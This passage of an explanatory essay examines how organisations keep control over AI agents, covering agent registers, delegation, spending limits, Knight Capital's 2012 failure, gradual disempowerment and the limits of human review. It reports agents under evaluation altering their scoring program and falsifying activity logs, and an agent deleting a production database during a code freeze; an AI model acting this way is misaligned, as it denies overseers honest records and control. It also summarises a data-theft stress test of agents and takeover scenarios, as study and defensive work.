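In November, Berg moves to another department. If her successor doesn't know about the agent, it stops on 31 December, its expiry date. Without that date, it would keep buying glue even if the workshop had closed.

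### The agent register

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every organisation that uses AI agents to keep a register with an entry much like Berg's. Each agent would have:

- a named owner;
- a one-line purpose, written by that owner;
- no more permissions than the purpose needs;
- an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it;
- a log written by the system that watches the agent, never by the agent.

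Rosenbacke and colleagues reason that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and they warn readers to treat it as rough. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

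The rule about the log has firmer support. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents being evaluated by OpenAI altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A human attorney often keeps the record of their own actions, and a court can punish them for lying. The threat of punishment does not deter an AI agent, so its owner needs a record that the agent cannot edit.

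Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their register to a power of attorney, which hands over control in writing, to a named person, within limits, and can be revoked. They claim that control handed to an agent today has none of these features, but some products do set limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues the boundaries in current systems and finds that Codex, a coding agent, has no network access by default, while Claude Code can confine its work to chosen directories. These boundaries restrict what the agent can reach, but they do not establish who owns the agent or when its task ends.

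The comparison also fails because some of the laws they cite, those on Britain's lasting power of attorney and its Swedish equivalent, exist largely so that an attorney can act after the person who signed has lost mental capacity. An organisation would normally want an AI agent to do the reverse and stop if nobody is able to supervise it. A better fit is another of their examples, the dead man's handle, which is a lever that stops a train when the driver lets go.

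Recording a limit in a register does not enforce it. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent had acknowledged the instruction, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that nothing in the software enforced it. The paper also reports an unenforced limit in its own system, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It concludes that the only way to expose the gap would have been to ask which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement. Berg should ask the same question about her $20,000 limit.

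*Agent Contracts* (2026) separates soft enforcement, which tells the agent how much of its budget remains, from hard enforcement, which halts it between actions. Soft enforcement may help the agent plan, but only hard enforcement works without the agent's cooperation. Hard enforcement cannot interrupt a call to the model midway, however, so a ceiling on computing costs is only approximate. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that stopping a program after it has passed a limit may be too late if it has already spent the money or done something irreversible. For purchases, the obvious solution is to check the limit before each order goes out.

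### Proving whom an agent acts for

A supplier that receives an order from Berg's agent has to check whether the agent represents the furniture maker and has the authority to place that order. Existing login systems are poorly suited to this. OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account on another, is designed for cases where the person is present to consent and authority passes only once. But agents often work while the person is away and hand parts of the job to other agents.

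Companies that apply OAuth unchanged tend to choose between two poor options, according to *AI Identity* (2026). They let the agent reuse the person's access token, so that it impersonates the person, or they give it a broad permanent key. If the agent impersonates Berg, the supplier cannot tell from its records whether Berg or the agent placed an order.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how to do this with three digital documents. The first identifies Berg, and the second identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations. Berg signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. The supplier checks her signature, confirms that the references match,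 and compares the order with the stated limits.

If the agent passes work to a second agent, the permissions should shrink or stay the same, and never grow. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives this rule an exact form. An agent's scope lists the resources it may use, $R$, and the combinations of actions it must not carry out, $X$, along with the types of action and classes of data open to it. When someone delegates to an agent whose role already has a scope, the agent ends up with

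$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{giver}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_{\text{agent}} = X_{\text{giver}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The rule for resources also applies to types of action and classes of data. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent may do only what both agents are permitted to do, and it must follow the prohibitions placed on either. Suppose Berg's agent may use six suppliers and asks a price-comparison agent for help. If the second agent's role covers four suppliers, and three of them are among Berg's six, it can deal with those three. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that the chain must begin with a user who has access to the resource, so Berg cannot give an agent access that she lacks herself.

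Cryptography can enforce the narrowing but cannot ensure that the initial scope is sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that some systems let a model select the scope. If the model selects too much, later agents will inherit limits that are too wide, even if those limits are enforced correctly. The survey also describes a useful precaution in which an intermediary holds the passwords and carries out approved operations, so the agent never receives a password it could leak.

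Revocation gets complicated when several people share an agent. If Berg withdraws her authority, a price-comparison agent that also works for the sales department shouldn't necessarily lose all its access. One scheme in the survey revokes the authority Berg granted and preserves access only where another independent chain of authority remains valid. Switching off the shared agent would be safer, but it would interrupt the sales department's work.

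All of this establishes that an order is authentic but, as with the message to a bomber crew, not that it is wise. Blackburn and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after the person who delegated to it has lost the authority to do so.

### How small purchases exceed a large limit

Suppose the company enforces Berg's $500 limit on each order but only records the $20,000 monthly limit without enforcing it. The agent places 12 orders a day at $480 each, and every order passes. Its 42nd order, on the fourth day, takes total spending past $20,000. After 22 working days it has placed 264 orders and spent $126,720, more than six times what Berg meant to allow.

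The remedy is a running total. Before the agent places order number $k$, for an amount $x_k$, the payment system checks that

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k \le 20{,}000$$

After 41 orders the total is $19,680, so the system blocks the 42nd and returns the decision to Berg. This works only if the total includes orders the company has placed but not yet paid for. If suppliers send their invoices after 30 days and the system counts only payments, the total stays at zero all month and the agent can spend the full $126,720.

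Two agents acting at once can also defeat the check. After 40 orders, $800 remains. If two copies of the agent each request $480 at the same moment, both may read the $800 balance and proceed, bringing the total to $20,160, which exceeds the $20,000 limit. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the system reserve the money before it authorises a payment. The first request then leaves $320, and the second fails.

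Handing work to other agents creates the same problem on a larger scale. If Berg's agent gives three helpers a copy of its monthly limit, together they can spend $60,000. *Concordat* avoids this by subtracting whatever a helper receives from the original agent's allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $1,000 could in effect give a helper minus $500 and have $1,500 left. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both faults in the next version.

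Some combinations of actions are dangerous in ways that a dollar total doesn't measure. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send email can use both to leak the documents. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session and blocks combinations that its operators have prohibited. To test it, Muruaga inserted an attacker's action directly into the agent's work, simulating an agent that had already been tricked. In one set of tests, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. The protection also reduced the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system's guarantee covers only combinations that someone has listed.

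Berg's agent could stay within $20,000 every month and still create a problem that nobody listed. If it always buys from the cheapest supplier, the other five may stop stocking what the workshop needs. The company would then depend on one supplier, even though each order was cheap and properly authorised.

### Trading limits and the failure of Knight Capital

Brokers faced these problems long before anyone used AI agents. Customers and automated programs can send orders very quickly through brokers' direct connections to stock exchanges. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market.

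The controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. According to SEC staff guidance, the broker must also restrict the trading systems to authorised people and immediately send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff.

The rule also requires brokers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). This seems wise, since a customer in a hurry to trade has an incentive to loosen a limit. The equivalent for AI is to put the spending limit in the company's payment system, where neither the agent nor its supplier can change it.

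Knight Capital, a large American broker, showed what happens without such checks. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Knight's automated router divided each customer order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop after filling a parent order.

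In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

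From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, around $10 million a minute. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

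Several missing checks could have prevented the failure or reduced the losses:

- Knight did not require a second person to review the installation.
- The router had no control that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
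- Staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's $2 million limit on the account was not connected to an automatic block on trading. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so if they built up at an even rate, the account passed the limit within the first second. An automatic block at that point would have kept the episode to a minor technical fault. Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions after the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and the router kept trading while they investigated.

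The market access rule already applied to Knight when this happened. Its compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that these satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether similar errors could occur elsewhere.

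Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Weak limits persisted after the case. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds and firms that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them. It also reminds brokers to make sure that temporarily raised limits return to their earlier level.

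The precedent strongly supports numerical limits that a separate system enforces before each action. It offers less guidance on the agent's judgement. A computer can compare a share order's price and quantity with a threshold, but the difference between a sensible contract and a foolish one is much harder to express. Company limits also protect the company first. On 1 August, Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so other investors paid or received distorted prices.

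### Whether control of each task adds up

Even if every company enforced its limits, the combined result might be one that nobody chose. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models an electricity grid in which more and more participants use AI to make decisions. In the model, AI could reduce the grid's efficiency if enough participants used it, nothing constrained their available actions, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. Limits on each participant can therefore help, but somebody has to set them with the whole grid in mind.

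A much broader worry is "gradual disempowerment", a concept that Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025 and contrast with scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote, own property and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and those that insist on using people will fall behind.

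Human judgement would then seem slow and expensive. Each time an institution bypassed it, people would lose some of the skill and standing they need to challenge later decisions. Losses in one area could also spread to others, for instance if companies that no longer depended on workers used their wealth to influence the law. People might eventually keep their votes and titles but have little influence over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and might plausibly lead to human extinction.

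This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Berg's agent could stay within every limit and still contribute to it if the company closed its purchasing department and, ten years later, nobody there knew how to buy supplies.

The argument makes the large assumptions that AI will become cheaper than people at nearly all important work, that competition will outweigh whatever holds institutions back, and that people will react too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on power stations, chip factories and investors, and a society in which most people were losing their income and influence might not keep supplying them smoothly.

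A study summarised by MIT formally models part of this mechanism. In the model, AI agents give people good information, which reduces their reason to learn things themselves. That learning also builds shared knowledge, which therefore shrinks as people learn less. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, its decline may become self-reinforcing. The study does not measure an actual economy.

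### The RAND model of human agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the loss of control measurable. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and treats people and AI systems as possible members of decision-making groups. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power.

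They propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A small example, not theirs, shows why membership matters. Suppose a five-member investment committee decides by majority, so that any three members form a minimal decisive coalition and there are ten such coalitions.

| Members of the committee | Human-only groups that can decide | Mixed groups | AI-only groups that can decide |
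|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The third replacement takes away the people's ability to decide anything by themselves and gives it to the AI systems, although each replacement looks like the one before. An organisation that counted only the people left on the committee would see a steady decline and could miss the change.

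Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways human agency could shrink. Organisations may remove people from decisions or give AI systems a share of the decision-making power. AI systems may also control the agenda by determining which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this last way the most subtle, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. If software picked three investments from a field of 300 and five people chose among them, the decision would still fall in the top row of the table. The measurement therefore has to include who prepared the choices as well as the vote count.

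The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Mathematically, that coalition could be one human dictator, so the end state describes concentrated power in general and is a loss of human control only if AI systems make up the coalition. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might then be unable to regain control. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complex.

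These are plausible reasons, but the mathematics doesn't show how likely the end state is or how soon it might arrive. It is mainly useful for suggesting what to watch. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. These signs are ambiguous, since a falling override rate, for example, may mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations have improved.

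### Whether competition, law and owners would correct the drift

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that market pressure could favour human control. Hospitals answer to their patients and banks to their regulators, so they can use AI in important decisions only as fast as they can defend those decisions afterwards. They should therefore prefer AI suppliers that can say who checked a system and who could stop it. Large investment funds own shares in companies throughout the economy and would lose money if the same AI error spread across them. Insurers could refuse cover where controls are poor. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of this is automatic. If buyers, insurers and owners don't ask for good controls, the first company to pay for them gets nothing in return, and only the law can remove that disadvantage.

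Ownership is another obstacle to the drift. AI agents may run a company, but its shareholders are still entitled to the profits and can replace the directors. On this view, people could delegate nearly all the work and keep the final say, as shareholders already do with human managers. But owners need to understand enough about the company to use their rights. If they depend on AI to tell them how it is doing and what the alternatives are, they face the agenda control that Boudreaux describes. Many people also own very little, and their influence has depended more on their work and votes.

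These forces would probably correct failures like Knight's much better than they would correct gradual disempowerment. Knight's owners could see a $460 million loss and knew which system had caused it. A company that lets its staff's skills fade may save money for years, and much of the eventual harm may fall on other people. Competition then rewards companies for letting those skills fade. The law could set a minimum level of human involvement, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider requiring some human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure. Legislators would have to pass such laws while voters still had enough influence to make them do so.

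Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A company could start doing this on its own. Berg's employer could switch off the purchasing agent for a week each year to see whether staff can still keep the workshop supplied. The exercise would cost some money and delay some deliveries, so a company under competitive pressure might skip it unless an insurer or regulator insisted.

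## When a human reviewer changes the outcome

Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring some human participation in high-stakes decisions, but a person who approves everything would satisfy that requirement. Human review counts as control only if the reviewer can notice a wrong recommendation, has the time and authority to reject it, and sometimes does reject one.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence research laboratory use the term "nominal human control" for the box-ticking described earlier, which fails this test. They draw on a NATO team's list of six conditions for real control. The person needs time, a free choice among the available actions, some means of changing the system's behaviour, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Each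 condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

How often reviewers reject recommendations can be misleading evidence that they are in control. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A fairly good reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, which comes to 30 correct rejections and 95 mistaken ones. Someone who rejected 125 recommendations at random would have the same rejection rate of 12.5% but would stop only about 6 of the 50 errors.

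Even the fairly good reviewer blocks three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $h$ the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one and $f$ the chance that she rejects a right one. If acting on a wrong recommendation costs $L$ and blocking a right one costs $B$, review does more good than harm when

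$$\frac{L}{B} > \frac{(1-e)f}{eh}$$

In this example, the right-hand side is about 3.2. The reviewer would be a nuisance for checking film recommendations but well worth having for checking missile targets, provided that a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed opportunity.

### How people respond to wrong advice

In the largest of the experiments on automation bias in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did this ten times, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and how well tested they said the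 source was.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure reliance on the advice rather than mistakes.

That survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance that a cadet would switch to it was 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested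 as when they read that it was still being tested. This difference had little effect on the matched members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training explains the difference between the two groups. The cadets were volunteers, they were better than the public at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, and they took the test three years later. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the kind of person who goes there. Neither survey used a working AI model, so the results are evidence about people's attitudes to AI advice but provide little evidence about how persuasive a current model would be.

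Kahn and colleagues also report a figure that is hard to interpret: both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust. They describe these as trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials is close to what they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice. Among the public, 702 people each did five easy rounds, and four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which gives 1,560 trials. The comparison uses 1,592. If every such round was counted, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected the advice. The same problem would make both groups look better at resisting wrong advice than they were.

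Other experiments have found much greater deference. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

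The timing of the advice might explain some of the large gap between 80% and 18%. In the aircraft task, everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave studied people who consult AI while they are still reasoning. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. The puzzles are also designed to invite error, and a trained reviewer working on familiar material would presumably do better.

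Better AI may make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks 100 recommendations a day encounters about five errors a day if 5% are wrong, but only about one every ten working days if 0.1% are wrong. At the lower rate, she has no errors to find on most days.

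*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests what happens when a reviewer expects few errors, although its reviewers appear to have been prompted AI models rather than people. When the prompt put the drafter's error rate at 3% and the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes a draft but added an average of 135 minutes later, based on the experiment's assumption that each missed error adds 600 minutes. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected it. People may be less consistent, but the result suggests that much of a reviewer's value comes from opening the source at all.

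### Whether a person improves on the AI

Reviewers can also make the outcome worse by wrongly overruling a machine. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to see how often people improve on AI. Nearly all used AI older than today's chatbots, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. Both papers use Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention,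 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The margins of error overlap, so the second figure doesn't show that the problem has grown. The newer analysis also calls for some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

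The averages hide the cases in which a human reviewer helps. In the 2024 analysis, combining a person with an AI produced a gain of 0.46 where the person was better at the task, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same screen layout and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI's 73% alone. Presumably people who can identify birds can also tell when the AI has misidentified one.

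This finding is awkward for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard, since AI is overtaking people at more and more tasks. It doesn't by itself justify removing reviewers, because the experiments mostly measure average performance. The inequality above shows that a reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she stops a few very serious errors. An organisation also can't tell whether the person or the AI is better at its own task without testing each alone and then both together, which few are likely to have done.

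Reviewers are probably most useful when they have information that the AI lacks. In the earlier example, purchasing manager Anna Berg phoned a supplier to ask whether its bank details had really changed. She didn't need to be better than the agent at reading invoices. The 2026 analysis is consistent with this, since human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

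### What happens when output doubles

Reviewers also need time, and AI tends to give them more to review. An insurer's AI system might recommend decisions on 60 claims an hour to four reviewers. Each reviewer would then handle 15 claims an hour, or one every 4 minutes without breaks. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a 4-minute check catches 80% of those, the reviewers miss 0.6 errors an hour, or about five in an eight-hour day. Suppose a 2-minute check catches only 40%. If the system's output doubles to 120 recommendations an hour, the insurer has several options.

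| Response to the extra output | Minutes per check | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hire four more reviewers | 4 | 1.2 |
| Check everything in half the time | 2 | 3.6 |
| Check half and approve the rest unseen | 4 | 3.6 |
| Check half and make the rest wait | 4 | 0.6 |

Rushing every check doubles the output but multiplies the missed errors by six, because twice as many claims contain twice as many errors and reviewers miss three times the share of them. Approving half the claims unseen does equally badly on these assumptions. It would do better than rushing if a 2-minute check were too short to open the claimant's documents, or if the insurer could tell in advance which claims were risky. Making claims wait keeps errors low, but 480 unchecked claims build up over an eight-hour day. An insurer under pressure from its customers would probably not tolerate that for long.

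Something similar happened at a software company where He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase, and the paper's cautious estimate of the gain linked to AI use is 1.46 times.

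The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The rest of the human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

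These percentages understate how much code no human reviewed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. It looks as though each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and extra pull requests got a quick approval or no review.

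The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by more bug fixes than expected over the next two weeks. The automated reviewers may have been doing a good job, or the lost human reviews may not have been catching much. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss many defects and would not detect code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and had no limit on its AI spending.

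The company may have done nothing wrong. Letting low-risk changes through without a human check is delegation, which may be sensible if someone chose it deliberately. The silent approvals are more worrying because they leave a record that a person reviewed the change, but the record doesn't show whether that person read it carefully and found no fault or just clicked a button.

### Review times in military targeting

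The same question came before Congress in September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Army Times reported that witnesses worried about software that only recommends targets, as well as weapons that choose their own. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.

Mysyshyn testified that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the speed made it hard to establish whether anyone had exercised real judgment before a strike. These are informed concerns, but in Army Times's account, none of the witnesses cited measurements of how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected a recommendation.

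The speed of the overall process is better documented. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. A faster process doesn't necessarily shorten the review. If the software saves three hours of gathering images, a commander could spend some of that time checking them, but evidence on whether commanders do so is missing.

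The most widely repeated claim about review times comes from early reports on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate lists of suspected combatants. The reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each name. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think this was probably incorrect and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Their correction is also tentative, so the claim is best treated as disputed. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how confident the system had to be. An attentive reviewer who correctly applied a loose threshold would still approve many bad targets.

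A missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators have said American forces were probably responsible. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and nobody has publicly established that AI played any part.

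Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the commission that, after operations, the Pentagon should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. It would help to also record how long each reviewer spent, what evidence they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation. Without those figures, the public can't check officials' assurances or critics' suspicions.

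The hearing also began with a case in which human judgment worked well, though it involved no AI. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The panic contradicted the obvious conclusion that they were attacking, and Ellison had the authority to act on what he saw. A reviewer looking at a target on a screen might have that authority but would not see the man's face.

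### Remedies for nominal approval

Probably the most promising remedy is to show reviewers independent evidence before the recommendation, so that they can form their own view and compare it with the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In the aircraft experiments, people answered before seeing the advice, and most resisted it when it was wrong. But because everyone answered first, the experiments cannot show how much the order helped. *Counting the Bandages* cites a related result from code review by AI models, in which removing misleading background information restored the models' ability to detect faults, but warning them about it did not.

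Adding an explanation to the recommendation is easier, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, but in 2026 people improved more with AI that gave them. An explanation may help a reviewer find the weak point in an argument, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing, particularly if the same model wrote both.

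Organisations can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch, but a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a reviewer misses a share $m$ of errors, the chance that she catches $n$ planted errors in a row is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $m \approx 3/n$, so a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing nearly 15% of errors overall. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same arithmetic for its rule that an organisation should have about 300 audits in a row with no errors before it stops reviewing a type of task on the grounds that errors are rarer than 1%.

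*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score can exaggerate how well review works. Planting copies of past mistakes that reviewers missed might reduce this problem. A planted target would be dangerous in a live military operation if the system could act on it, so exercises are a better place for such tests. The tests should also include correct recommendations that look suspicious, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

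The workload figures are a direct reason to limit how many recommendations each person receives. For companies, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. Boardman and McNeish similarly suggest that when there are more military systems than people can supervise, limiting in advance what the systems may do might be the only feasible form of control.

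Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, but 5 seconds is less time than Horowitz and Kahn gave people to look at a single aircraft with a guide to its features. It would also let one reviewer approve 720 attacks an hour. A better rule would cap how many attacks a reviewer can approve, based on how long a competent person needs to check the evidence for each type of target. Commanders would object that an enemy without such a cap could move faster, which is true for incoming missiles but matters much less when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

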